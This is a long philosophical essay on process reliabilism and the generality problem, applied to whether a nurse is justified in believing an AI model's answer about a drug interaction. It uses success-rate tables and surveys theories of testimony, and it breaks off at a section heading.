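# Which process must be reliable before an AI's answer justifies belief

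## The question and the ideas it needs

Process reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. A lucky guess can therefore be true but unjustified. Philosophers developed the theory for eyesight, memory and reasoning, but it applies just as naturally to beliefs people form by accepting an AI model's answers. It is hard to apply in practice because the same answer can be described in many ways, such as an output of this model, an answer to this sort of question, or a reply to this exact wording, and the success rate can be different for each description. Anyone deciding whether to believe the answer has to know which rate matters.

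### Process reliabilism

The standard version comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He wanted to explain why people ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others not. His explanation could use belief, truth, cause and statistical frequency, but not terms such as "evidence", "reason" or "justified", which themselves need explaining.

Much of the paper's first half criticizes theories that judge whether a belief is justified without considering how the person came to hold it. One counterexample involves a man named Humperdink, who takes lessons in bogus logic from Elmer Fraud, a teacher he has no reason to trust. Fraud teaches that any "either/or" statement with at least forty parts is very probably true. Humperdink encounters a forty-part statement whose seventh part is "I exist". He doesn't notice that this part alone makes the whole statement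 true, and he believes the statement only because of Fraud's rule. His belief cannot be false, but it is still unjustified because of what caused it.

Goldman's examples of bad causes of belief are wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalization and confused reasoning, which often lead to error. His good ones are ordinary perception, memory, sound reasoning and introspection, which mostly lead to truth. In outline, he proposes that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process that caused it is. This also handles differences of degree. Someone who glimpses a mountain goat far off is less justified in believing it is a goat than someone who gets a good look from thirty yards, and hurried, distant looks do go wrong more often.

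Goldman declines to give a number for how reliable a process must be, because he considers the ordinary idea of justification vague on this point. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold well above one half. The word "tends" is also vague. It could refer to how often the process actually yields truth over the long run, or to how often it would do so in realistic situations that never come about. For most purposes, people assume that the two figures roughly agree.

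Two refinements will matter for AI. Good reasoning can reach a false conclusion if it starts from false premises, so Goldman requires only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. A conclusion is justified if the reasoning is conditionally reliable and the beliefs that went into it were already justified. The second refinement concerns reasons for doubt. Jones has good memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him a made-up story that contradicts those memories, but he goes on believing the memories. Goldman concludes that Jones is no longer justified, because proper use of what he heard would have led him to stop believing them. Philosophers call a consideration like the parents' story a defeater. A nurse who has read a credible notice that a model is failing on drug questions is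 in much the same position as Jones, even if the notice is mistaken.

Reliabilism does not require people to know that their beliefs are justified, or to be able to defend them. Someone who has forgotten the evidence for a belief can still be justified in holding it. Critics have objected to this and to much else, but reliabilism remains one of the leading theories of justification, as Beddor notes in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (2026). In that survey, Beddor takes the theory's problems seriously and looks for ways to fix them.

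### Tokens, types and the generality problem

The word "process" can mean a token or a type. A process token is one particular episode of belief formation, such as the nurse believing this answer at ten past three this afternoon. A process type is a kind of episode, such as believing what a model says about drugs. Goldman means types. He defines a process as a procedure that turns inputs into outputs, and remarks that only types have statistical properties like yielding truth 80% of the time. An episode happens once and its belief is either true or false, so calculating a rate requires grouping it with other episodes, which means choosing a type.

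Every episode belongs to many types, though. Goldman saw straight away that a type could be so narrow that it has only one instance. If reliability is measured by actual outcomes, that process is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. Every true belief would then be justified, including lucky guesses. He thought that we ordinarily sort processes into broad types, but admitted that he could not say exactly how.

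Nearly twenty years later Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, turned that admission into the central objection to the theory. In their example Smith, who has good eyesight and knows her trees, looks out of a window one sunny afternoon, sees a maple in plain view and believes that there is a maple near the house. She is obviously justified, but there are endless true descriptions of the process by which she formed the belief, and they differ in how reliable they make it. She formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She also judged a tree from the shape of its leaves, and went from one very specific image on the retina to the belief that a maple is nearby. Because the window was a solid obstruction, she also identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people are generally terrible at.

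The generality problem is the problem of saying which of these types must be reliable. Conee and Feldman argue that until someone solves it, process reliabilism is "radically incomplete" and has no consequences for whether Smith is justified. They complain that philosophers often miss this when they describe the process in one way, notice that it is reliable under that description, and announce that reliabilism gives the right result.

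Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. First, the choice of type must follow from a principle, so that nobody picks types case by case to match a verdict already reached. Second, the types it picks must have success rates that plausibly correspond to how justified the resulting beliefs are. Third, the principle must stay reliabilist in spirit. A principle that recognised just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would fail the third condition, because the evidence would then determine which beliefs are justified and reliability would play no part.

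They illustrate the first condition with a horse race. Suppose someone claims that a horse wins because it is "the suitable type" of horse, and explains after each race which feature made the winner suitable. The claim can never fail, and nobody learns anything about horses from it. "The relevant type of process" is equally empty without a general account of relevance. That account may be vague in borderline cases and may vary with context, but it must be in place before anyone uses it to judge particular cases.

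Conee and Feldman considered candidate rules drawn from common sense, science and the context of the conversation, and judged the prospects "worse than bleak". Some philosophers are more hopeful, but no reply has won general agreement, and the reference site PhilPapers describes the verdict as still out. *Reliabilism and the Generality Problem*, a 2016 Notre Dame dissertation, argues that if reliabilists must supply a theory of relevant types, so must the defenders of almost every competing theory. That may well be right, and it would be a good answer to a philosopher who prefers a rival theory, but it doesn't help someone with a particular answer and several success rates decide which rate to use.

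Even after the type is fixed, someone has to decide which situations count toward its success rate. Conee and Feldman treat this as a separate task. They borrow a working answer from the philosopher William Alston, who considers a type reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths across a wide range of the situations people typically meet. The set of cases over which a type's reliability is counted is its range of evaluation, and it covers a particular period of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Frise's example that believing the weather forecast is a more reliable process now than it was twenty years ago, so its success rate depends on which years are counted. The period counted also matters for believing an AI model that its developer keeps updating.

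### An AI's answer as testimony

In philosophy, testimony means telling somebody something. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can do it, since many accounts require a person who intends to inform and can answer for what they say. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, go further and argue that because nobody can hold a machine responsible for its claims, its outputs give no reason for belief unless a human takes responsibility for them. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, agrees that machines lack intentions but suggests a separate category, "AI-testimony". It covers output that carries a proposition, that an AI generated and delivered with no other person directly involved, and that the listener takes in much as they would a human's telling. An assistant that looks up vaccination figures in a database and composes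 a reply meets the second condition, but a recorded voice on a defibrillator does not. For questions about reliability, the listener's side is the one that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes Jennifer Lackey's distinction between what a speaker intends to convey and what a hearer reasonably takes an act of communication as conveying. Lackey herself reserves testimony for persons, but in a broad sense based on the hearer's side, an AI's answer counts as testimony whenever a person believes it on the model's say-so. Using the word this way doesn't answer Sparrow and Flenady's worry about responsibility, but a process reliabilist will deny that a belief needs a responsible speaker behind it to be justified.

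### The nurse's question

The generality problem is no smaller for software than for eyesight. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses "computational reliabilism", which adapts Goldman's theory to the outputs of computers. On this account, a computational process is reliable when it usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases in which people use it. The definition is sensible, but whether a process meets it depends on how we define the "kinds of cases".

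In an invented example, a nurse asks an AI model whether two drugs may be taken together and believes its answer. The pair is rare in practice. The system's log records that the model looked the pair up in a database before answering. People have tested the model in several ways, with the following results.

| Process type | Right answers | Reliability | Does the nurse's answer belong to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
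| Any question put to the model | 9,000 of 10,000 | 90% | Yes |
| Drug-interaction questions | 400 of 500 | 80% | Yes |
| Drug interactions, common pairs | 376 of 400 | 94% | No |
| Drug interactions, rare pairs | 24 of 100 | 24% | Yes |
| The nurse's own question, in ten equivalent wordings | 6 of 10 | 60% | Yes |
| Rare pairs, log shows a database lookup | 18 of 20 | 90% | Yes |
| Rare pairs, no lookup | 6 of 80 | 7.5% | No |

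The table shows the share of the model's answers that are right, while Goldman's theory is about the share of the nurse's beliefs that are true. The two shares are the same as long as the nurse believes whatever the model says, but they can differ once the nurse starts accepting some answers and rejecting others.

One answer, then, belongs to five of the seven types, with success rates of 90%, 80%, 24%, 60% and 90%. All five figures are correct, so a salesman for the model can truthfully quote 90% and a worried pharmacist 24%, each describing the process that produced this answer. If the threshold for justified belief is above 80% but no higher than 90%, the nurse's belief meets it under two of the types and falls short under three. As in the horse race, someone who already trusts the answer can always find a type that supports it.

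Describing a process more narrowly can raise or lower its reliability, and a narrower type isn't necessarily a better guide just because it fits the case more closely. Textbook illustrations can suggest that reliability always rises as the description gets more exact. PhilPapers, for example, treats the belief that one is looking at a computer as a product of sight, then of sight in good conditions, then of sight in good conditions at this very place and time, and each type is more reliable than the last. In the nurse's case, however, the rate is 90% for questions of any kind, 80% for drug interactions, 24% for rare pairs, and 90% for rare pairs with a lookup.

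The arithmetic behind this is worth a moment. The success rate of a broad type is the average of the rates of the narrower types that make it up, weighted by how many cases each contributes. Common pairs are four fifths of the drug-interaction questions and rare pairs one fifth, so

0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 24% = 75.2% + 4.8% = 80%.

Rare pairs split in the same way into those with a lookup and those without:

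0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 18% + 6% = 24%.

When a split separates cases with different success rates, at least one part has a higher rate than the whole and at least one has a lower rate, because the overall rate is an average of the parts. Narrowing can therefore raise or lower the rate for the nurse's answer, depending on which part the answer falls in.

The two 90% figures agree by coincidence. If the model had skipped the lookup, its overall score would still have been 90%, but the rate for rare pairs answered without the lookup is 7.5%. Someone relying on the overall score could not have told whether the model had used the lookup.

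The types also can't all be ranked from broad to narrow. "The nurse's own question, in ten equivalent wordings" and "rare pairs with a lookup" are both narrower than "rare pairs", but neither contains the other, because the first covers one pair of drugs in varied wordings and the second covers many pairs but fixes how the model got its answer. A rule to use the narrowest type available therefore wouldn't settle whether to use 60% or 90%. Combining the two gives a narrower type, this question with a lookup, but the table has no figure for it. Adding the exact wording and the exact minute shrinks the type to the single answer the nurse received, with a rate of either 100% or 0%. Finding out which would mean finding out whether the drugs are safe together, which is what the nurse was asking.

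### The decisions, in order

Someone who has to judge an answer like this one, whether as its user, as an evaluator of the model or as an overseer of the hospital's system, faces these decisions:

1. Whose process to judge. It could be the nurse's habit of believing the model, the computation that produced the answer, or both together as one extended process. Goldman counted only what goes on inside the believer's nervous system, and was hesitant about it.
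2. Whether the nurse needs evidence that the model is reliable, as reductionists about testimony maintain, or may believe the answer so long as there is no reason for doubt.
3. Which process type counts, and whether any general rule picks out one row of the table.
4. How to measure each candidate: the model as a whole, the task and kind of case, the question across its wordings, and the reasoning trace, which is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Part of this is deciding whether a database lookup or a pharmacist's review belongs inside the process or outside it.
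5. How to state the result, so that whoever reads "90% reliable" in an evaluation or an oversight rule can tell what it is 90% of.

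## Deciding whose process is judged: the listener's, the machine's or both

Before the nurse has a belief about the drugs, the model computes an answer and the nurse accepts it. Reliabilists disagree about whether the process that has to be reliable includes both steps. Goldman counted only the nurse's part, because he thought justification depends on how well believers handle whatever reaches them from outside. Other philosophers also count what happened in the source if the source is a person, and some would include machines too. The choice between these views determines what an evaluator has to test.

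### The listener's filter

On the narrow view, the process lies wholly inside the listener. To work out what this requires, Fricker assumes in *Unreliable Testimony* that a listener has a single method for dealing with whatever people tell her, and that it ends in either belief or holding back. People lie and make mistakes, so she can easily encounter false statements. Her method is therefore reliable only if it includes a filter that would detect every such statement and stop her from believing it. The filter need not be conscious. She might weigh a speaker's motives, or just feel an unease that she never puts into words.

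"Every" is a strict standard. Fricker is writing about knowledge, and by reliability she means that the belief could not easily have been false, a property philosophers call safety. Justified belief needs only a method that produces a high share of true beliefs. Fricker expects methods that do well on one standard to do well on the other, although neither guarantees the other.

Whether a filter is effective depends on where the listener is. Fricker's example is Ella, a teenager whose friends seldom lie and do it badly, so she can always tell. When her family moves to a city where her new classmates lie often and expertly, her skill is unchanged but no longer works. At the extreme, someone who believes everything she hears has a reliable method if everyone around her tells the truth, or if a guardian angel corrects each falsehood. Fricker calls this method Blind Trust and thinks poorly of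 it even when it succeeds, because it would fail in most other surroundings. She prefers a method that is "robustly" reliable, meaning it works across a good range of environments.

An evaluator who takes the narrow view is testing the nurse, but can't ignore the machine, because it supplies the falsehoods the nurse has to catch. The evaluator would show the nurse right and wrong answers, in the same proportions and as plausible as those the nurse sees at work, and record which ones the nurse believes.

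Fricker points out in a footnote that the result also depends on how the evaluator describes the method. Suppose a mechanic is always right about cars but hopeless at driving directions, and a customer would believe him about either. The customer's belief about the engine is reliable if only beliefs about cars count, and unreliable if directions count as well. In the same way, "believing what S says", for a particular speaker S, usually sets an easier standard than "believing what one is told", which includes the other speakers the listener might have asked. Fricker prefers the broad description but doesn't defend it at length. For the nurse, the broad description would cover colleagues, package leaflets and any other chatbot within reach, so a test with just one model applies the easier standard.

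Fricker also comes to doubt that knowledge requires this kind of reliability. In one example, Maud often works late and tells her husband Cyril so, but occasionally she has been with a lover and lies about it flawlessly. Fricker thinks Cyril knows where Maud was on an evening when she did work late, although he would have believed the lie too. Fricker is much less willing to say that a listener gains knowledge from a speaker who is right only by luck, because that speaker has no knowledge to pass on. The two cases differ in the speaker, which is a problem for anyone who wants to look only at the listener.

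### Extending the process into the speaker

In *Relying on Others* (2010), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that the process that forms a listener's belief includes the testimony and whatever went on in the speaker's mind to produce it.

Goldberg's main argument compares testimony with memory. If someone formed a belief by guessing last year and remembers it perfectly today, the belief is still unjustified, because whether a remembered belief is justified depends partly on how the person first formed it. Goldberg thinks testimony works the same way, except that the first stage takes place in the speaker and the second in the listener. To make the comparison fit, he broadens Goldman's idea of a process that takes beliefs as inputs. In his version, the input can be any output of a cognitive process whose own reliability we can assess, including a speaker's statement.

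Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, finds this too loose because it might also cover perceptual beliefs, which start from the outputs of earlier stages in the perceptual system. Goldberg wants to keep perception separate from testimony. Gerken also thinks the comparison with memory obscures whose process is unreliable, since a person who remembers an old guess made that guess themselves, while a person who believes a bad speaker is relying on somebody else's unreliable process.

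Gerken uses a case from the philosopher Frederick Schmitt to separate the two views. A doctor tests a patient thoroughly for strep throat and announces that the patient certainly has it, and the patient believes it. In a second version, the test only looks thorough, and the doctor is guessing. Schmitt thinks the patient is equally justified in both cases. If the process being judged includes the doctor's part, the patient who got the guess is unjustified. Goldberg replies that the only support for Schmitt's verdict is that the patient can't tell the cases apart, and that the verdict cuts the link between justification and truth. Gerken thinks a defender of the narrow view has better reasons than that, and can say that the doctor's guessing keeps the patient from knowing but leaves the belief justified.

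The nurse's situation is similar. The log records a database lookup, but the nurse could have seen the same words on the screen if the model had skipped it. On the narrow view, the nurse's process would have been the same either way. If the process includes the source, a belief formed with the lookup comes from a process that is right 90% of the time on rare pairs, and a belief formed without it comes from one that is right 7.5% of the time. The narrow view seems fair if the hospital wants to know whether the nurse did anything wrong, but the hospital should count the lookup when deciding whether to act on the answer.

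### From speakers to machines

Goldberg wouldn't extend the process that far for a machine. *Testimonial reliance* (Goldberg 2022) still rejects accounts of testimony that look only at the individual listener, but in a 2012 paper he denied that the process extends into instruments. He argued that the process can't include a belief's entire causal history, so there has to be a cut-off. He included only sources that we can judge as thinkers, for their rationality and responsibility as well as their reliability, which covers speakers but not thermometers.

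In *JFGI*, Michaelian (2014) argues against this cut-off. He points out that we do judge instruments, though mostly for reliability. He also thinks that where a process ends should depend on what the process is like, not on whether we are willing to hold its parts responsible. One alternative is to separate things that carry information from things that process it. A tree's rings carry information about its age, so they stay outside the process, but a device that calculates the age of trees can be part of it. By the same test, so can a language model.

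Michaelian imagines someone who has been indoors all day and learns that it is about 35°C outside, either from a person who has just come in or from a thermometer on the wall of the building. In both cases the belief is only as good as its source. If the person's thinking is part of the process, it's hard to see why the thermometer's workings aren't. Michaelian calls this view distributed reliabilism. *Socially Distributed Cognition and the Epistemology of Testimony* goes further, dropping the usual demands that individual speakers be competent and honest and that individual listeners be able to tell whether they are.

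But Michaelian argues only that if the process extends into speakers, it also extends into instruments. Readers whom Gerken has persuaded that it does not extend into speakers therefore have no reason to extend it into instruments. Distributed reliabilism also faces a problem, which Michaelian acknowledges. A man called Temp reads the temperature from a broken thermometer that gives random readings, while a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match. Temp's beliefs are reliably true, but he does not seem to know the temperature. An evaluator who checked only his final beliefs would mark them all correct and would not discover that the thermometer was broken.

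Fricker isn't convinced by Goldberg's extension either, but she accepts that a device can be part of the listener's method if it is always there, as glasses are for someone short-sighted. A model that comments on every prescription the nurse handles might be like glasses in this way, but one that the nurse consults twice a week is not much like them.

### Testifier or instrument

If Goldberg is right to include speakers and exclude instruments, the process we should judge depends on whether an AI model is a speaker or an instrument. If it testifies, its computation is part of the nurse's process, so the lookup counts toward whether that process is reliable. If it is an instrument, the process is the nurse's alone and the computation is part of the surroundings. The words on the screen and the model's success rate are the same in either case.

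Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, claims that within reliabilism, the ability to deceive distinguishes testifiers from instruments. Since engineers can design robots that deceive, he concludes that some robots are testifiers. Ganapini (2021), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots (Research Summary)*, highlights another part of his case, how people treat robots. We blame a person who tells us something false, but we don't strictly blame a watch. If people come to see robots as honest or deceitful, robots may in effect become testifiers. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) also starts from how people treat AI systems. It contrasts speakers, whose claims we challenge and whose retractions we accept, with thermometers, which we check for calibration but never for honesty.

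Even if Wheeler is right, his conclusion doesn't satisfy Goldberg's condition. Goldberg requires a source that we can hold to standards of rationality and responsibility, and a machine might be able to deceive without being responsible for anything. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, also doubted that the chatbots then in wide use could deceive, but the argument about responsibility holds whether or not they could.

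Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects the idea that the testimony comes from the people who wrote the model's training text, because those people never intended to tell the user anything. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly concludes that a model inherits the products of people telling each other things, but not a speaker's standing. The human origin of the text supports a belief only if the corrections that kept the original claims accurate survive training.

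Freiman's own solution is a third category, technology-based belief, which covers beliefs that come from a non-human source in natural language. Existing categories don't fit these beliefs well, because philosophers' accounts of instruments deal with needles and indicator lights and rarely with sentences, while their accounts of testimony assume a human speaker. The new category describes the nurse's belief accurately, but Iizuka objects that Freiman gives no conditions under which such a belief is justified, so an evaluator can't use the category to decide which process to test.

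Ernest Sosa's view makes the classification matter less. His 2006 paper treats testimony as a kind of instrumental knowledge, with language as the instrument. On Iizuka's reading, the source in both cases must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is. (The next section covers whether users need such a basis.) Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller objected in 2019 that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so none is reliable, and Sosa would have to say that hardly anyone is justified in believing a clock. Iizuka answers this well by pointing out that someone who sees a clock showing six seconds past 1:55 ordinarily believes that it is about 1:55, and a small error doesn't make that false.

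Iizuka thinks Sosa's condition needs correcting, because people don't always take a source at face value. A clock that is always ten minutes fast is a good source for someone who knows it is fast. The source must then be stable, meaning that its output varies with the facts in a regular way. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often mistranslated philosophical terms into Japanese, but that a user who learned its habits could put the right terms back. In an extreme case, suppose the model answers every question about a drug pair with only "safe" or "unsafe". On rare pairs without a lookup, it is right in 6 of 80 cases. A nurse who read the log and believed the opposite of each of those answers would be right in 74 of the 80, or 92.5%.

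On questions about reliability, Sosa and Michaelian seem to have the stronger position. A model can make the nurse's beliefs more or less likely to be true whether or not it counts as a speaker, and an evaluator can measure this effect without settling that question.

### A trusting nurse and a careful one

Iizuka supplies a simple model for the measurement. Let *a* be the probability that the source's answer is right, and *b* the probability that the listener sorts an answer correctly, believing it if it is right and ignoring it if it is wrong. The share of the listener's beliefs that are true is then

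*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

A listener who filters answers well can make up for a mediocre source. If the source is right 60% of the time and the listener sorts true answers from false ones correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the resulting beliefs are true. Iizuka warns that nobody yet knows how well people filter AI answers, since the signs that reveal a human's mistakes may be missing from a machine's.

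Two nurses use the model from the invented example. One believes every answer, and the other sorts answers correctly 90% of the time. The table shows what happens when each receives a thousand answers about common pairs, where the model is right 94% of the time, and a thousand about rare pairs, where it is right 24% of the time.

| Listener | Drug pairs | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed | Share of beliefs true |
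|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Common | 940 of 940 | 60 of 60 | 94% |
| Trusting | Rare | 240 of 240 | 760 of 760 | 24% |
| Careful | Common | 846 of 940 | 6 of 60 | 99.3% |
| Careful | Rare | 216 of 240 | 76 of 760 | 74% |

Every view can accept that 94% of the trusting nurse's beliefs are true on a ward where only common pairs come up, but they disagree about which process deserves the credit. On the narrow view the process is Blind Trust, which happens to be used on a favourable ward. The nurse would use the same process on a ward full of rare pairs, where 24% of the resulting beliefs would be true. On the distributed view the process is this nurse together with this model, and the model deserves most of the credit. Goldberg would agree with the distributed view if the model were a testifier and with the narrow view if it were an instrument.

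The careful nurse asking about rare pairs is the harder case. If an evaluator takes the narrow view and counts all drug questions, in their usual ratio of four common to one rare, 97.3% of the nurse's beliefs are true. If only rare pairs count, the figure is 74%. As with Fricker's mechanic, the evaluator still has to choose which questions to count, even when judging only the listener's process. The nurse fails Fricker's strict standard for knowledge either way, because one wrong answer in ten still gets through.

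On the distributed view, the nurse and the model together also score 74% on rare pairs. They would need a filter that is right almost 97% of the time to reach 90%. Even if the nurse had such a filter, the comparison with memory suggests that the belief would still be unjustified, because the source is poor and poor inputs make the output unreliable. Michaelian does say that unreliable testimony makes the listener's belief unjustified, whatever the listener thinks of the testimony. That seems too harsh here. Fricker notes that memory normally has no filter at the point of recall, so it is reliable only if what went in was good. A listener, however, can discard bad answers before believing them, so what matters is how well the filter fits the source.

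Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, argues that if reliability is what matters, listeners don't need to monitor what they hear. The table supports this for common pairs, if 94% is good enough. The careful nurse gains about five percentage points on those pairs but ignores 94 right answers. On rare pairs, monitoring raises reliability from 24% to 74%. A hospital could also improve reliability by getting a better model. Fricker likewise argues that with human testimony, we can train the listeners or improve what they hear.

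### Reading an evaluation report

You can tell which view an evaluator has assumed from what they count as one case and what stays the same across cases. If each case is a person's decision to believe or reject an answer, and the person stays the same while the sources vary, the evaluator has taken the narrow view. If each case is a belief someone formed after using one particular model, the evaluator has taken the distributed view. An evaluator who examines how a colleague reached the advice they gave the nurse, but treats the model's answers as part of the surroundings, is following Goldberg. In many reports, each case is an answer from the model, with no listener involved. Those evaluators have measured *a* but not *b*, so they haven't measured the whole process behind anyone's belief, whichever of these views is right.

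Testing only the model is enough for conclusions about the model, but not for conclusions about the listener's beliefs. If a model is right on 80% of drug-interaction test questions, 80% of what nurses learn from it will be true only if they ask the same mix of questions as the test and believe whatever they read. Suppose the trusting nurse knows the common pairs by heart and asks the model only about rare ones. The model still scores 80% on the test, but only 24% of the beliefs the nurse gets from it are true. To judge those beliefs, the evaluator would also have to find out which questions nurses ask and which answers they believe.

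## Deciding whether the listener needs evidence of reliability

Most people who ask an AI model a question have never seen test results for it. Suppose the nurse hasn't either, but believes the model's answer about the two drugs. Reductionists about testimony hold that this belief is unjustified however reliable the model is, because the nurse has no positive reason to think it is reliable. Anti-reductionists hold that the nurse needs no such reason, as long as nothing counts against the answer. Philosophers have argued about this for more than 250 years, nearly always with human speakers in mind. Whether a hospital must show nurses a model's scores or only warn them about its failures depends on which view is right.

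### Reductionism, global and local

Reductionism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, requires a listener to have positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. The listener must also have no undefeated reason to think the claim false or unlikely. The view goes back to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that our confidence in witnesses comes only from having observed that the facts usually match their reports (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*). On this view, believing someone is an ordinary inference from experience, so its justification "reduces" to that of perception, memory and induction. Reductionists mainly want to avoid gullibility. If positive reasons weren't required, they say, you could justifiably believe a random blogger just because you knew nothing against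 him.

Global reductionists require the listener to have reasons to think that testimony in general is mostly true. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect such reasons. To check what Alice says, I may have to ask Bill, and to check Bill I may have to ask Carly, and so on until I run out of people or come back to Alice. Nobody has time, either, to personally confirm a fair sample of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology.

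Local reductionists ask only for reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Elizabeth Fricker, the best-known defender of this view, requires a listener to assess whether the speaker is sincere and competent by looking for the best explanation of why the speaker said what they said. DuVall's master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), illustrates this with a friend who reports seeing flying saucers. The friend may be joking, unwell, or right, and you should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about.

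Fricker also objects to the global view because testimony varies too much to be treated as one thing. Your friends are excellent authorities on which music they like but may be poor ones on politics, so a single success rate for "what people say" is little use for judging either. In effect, she objects that global reductionists have chosen too broad a process type.

Local reductionists have to choose a type as well. Since a single episode has no success rate, "this occasion" has to mean occasions like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's sample inference about a friend's new puppy uses the premise that the friend usually tells the truth, especially in such contexts and on such subjects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar inference, based on the past reliability of the speaker, or of people like the speaker, about "things like p", where p is the claim. Both inferences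 require someone to decide first which cases are similar enough to count.

The choice makes a large difference for the nurse's model, which is right 80% of the time about drug interactions and 24% of the time about rare pairs. The 90% score doesn't show this variation, even though it is about this particular speaker and so seems to be what a local reductionist wants.

### Reliable at what?

In 2010 the philosopher Michael Bishop argued that this problem also faces people who aren't reliabilists, as long as they accept the modest claim that people can sometimes justify a belief by knowing that they reached it in a highly reliable way. Bishop calls this reflective justification. He discusses Sandra, who relies on a model of heart attacks and has good grounds for thinking the model reliable. But her reasoning belongs to many types, and the model's record is the success rate of only one of them,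 so we need to explain why that rate supports her belief rather than the rate of another type. A philosopher who thinks that justification is entirely a matter of evidence has to explain this too, because the evidence here is a success rate. If Sandra trusts the record because reliable experts told her about it, the same question arises about the experts.

For Bishop, the problem arises only when someone appeals to reliability, so not every justified belief raises it, but reductionists about testimony always make that appeal. Before the 90% score can count as a reason to believe the answer about the two drugs, the nurse needs grounds for grouping this question with the 10,000 test questions rather than with the 100 about rare pairs.

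Personal experience with the model doesn't remove the need for this step. Suppose the nurse has checked twenty of the model's answers, all about common pairs. At a 94% success rate, about nineteen should be right, and there is a 29% chance that all twenty are. A perfect record would be good evidence about common pairs but almost no evidence about rare ones, where the model is wrong three times out of four.

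An evidentialist could reply to Bishop that no theory of types is necessary, because the nurse should use everything they know about the case. This is sensible advice, and it explains why learning that a pair is rare should matter. But the nurse would still need a way to combine the 90% for lookups with the 60% for this question's ten wordings.

The ban on reasons that rest on testimony creates a further problem. Test scores reach the nurse as testimony from whoever ran the tests, and a nurse who checks the model against a drug reference is relying on the people who wrote it. A strict reading of the ban would leave hardly anyone justified in believing a machine or a pharmacist about medicines. A reductionist can reply that the chain of testimony only has to end in something observed, such as years of finding that the hospital's reference book is right. But this is hard to observe on a ward,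 because a bad drug interaction may take days to appear and may be mistaken for the patient's existing illness.

### Trust without evidence

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, argued in 1764 against the reductionist view that we learn to trust people from experience. If we did, he said, trust would be weakest in childhood and grow from there, but small children believe nearly everything, and experience makes them more careful. He concluded that trust is a gift of nature. Modern anti-reductionists say that a listener has a presumptive right to believe what people say, which lasts until a defeater turns up.

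The strongest argument for this view is still that young children learn from their parents. A three-year-old surely does, though she hasn't lived long enough to have checked their record. Adults are sometimes in the same position, as when you ask a stranger in a foreign country the way to your hotel and believe the answer, knowing almost nothing about the stranger or how honest people there tend to be. Local reductionists reply that the setting supplies more evidence than it seems to. Michaelian and other critics of Fricker's requirement to assess the speaker argue that people are bad at noticing when testimony is false. If so, the requirement would leave us with far less justified belief than we think we have.

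Some anti-reductionists, including Goldberg, also expect listeners to stay alert for signs of trouble. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it isn't obvious that they still disagree with Fricker about anything except the label. I think the difference still matters for the nurse. Goldberg's view allows an alert nurse who notices nothing wrong to believe the model, while Fricker's also requires the nurse to have a positive reason.

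Reid's own argument doesn't carry over well to machines. It depends on people naturally tending to tell the truth and sensing when someone shouldn't be trusted. A model's tendency to give true answers comes from its training and can be strong on one subject and almost absent on another. And people developed their sense of whom to trust by dealing with other people.

### Burge's rational source

Tyler Burge's 1993 paper *Content Preservation* offered a more general basis for trust. Its Acceptance Principle holds that a person is entitled to accept something that is intelligible to them and presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that, for Burge, a justification consists of reasons, while an entitlement is a right to believe something, which a person can have without having reasons or even being able to understand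 what the right rests on.

*Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) sets out Burge's two-step argument for the principle. First, an intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source, because only a being that forms beliefs and intentions for reasons can put a thought into words. Second, a rational source is a sign of truth, because such a being perceives, remembers and reasons well enough to be right about most things. So an intelligible assertion is a sign of truth, though other evidence can override it. Burge knew that lying can be rational, but he replied that one of reason's functions is to present truth regardless of anyone's private interests. On his view, a liar uses reason contrary to that function, and a listener with no special grounds for suspicion may presume that this isn't happening. The argument doesn't require a human speaker, and Graham writes that the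 source could be "a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob".

Graham accepts the principle but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason. A rabbit's alarm system has the function of detecting danger, yet most of its alarms may be false, so having a function doesn't guarantee performing it reliably. Honest speakers spread truth only if their beliefs are true, and many of those beliefs depend on perception, which Burge came to think isn't inherently reliable. Reason could also have the function of giving true beliefs to the person reasoning but not to others. Graham thinks people are reliably sincere, but he attributes this to contingent facts about human life.

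On Burge's view, the entitlement extends to any rational source, but on Graham's, nobody can assume it extends to a new kind of speaker before finding out how that speaker behaves.

### Whether the entitlement covers a language model

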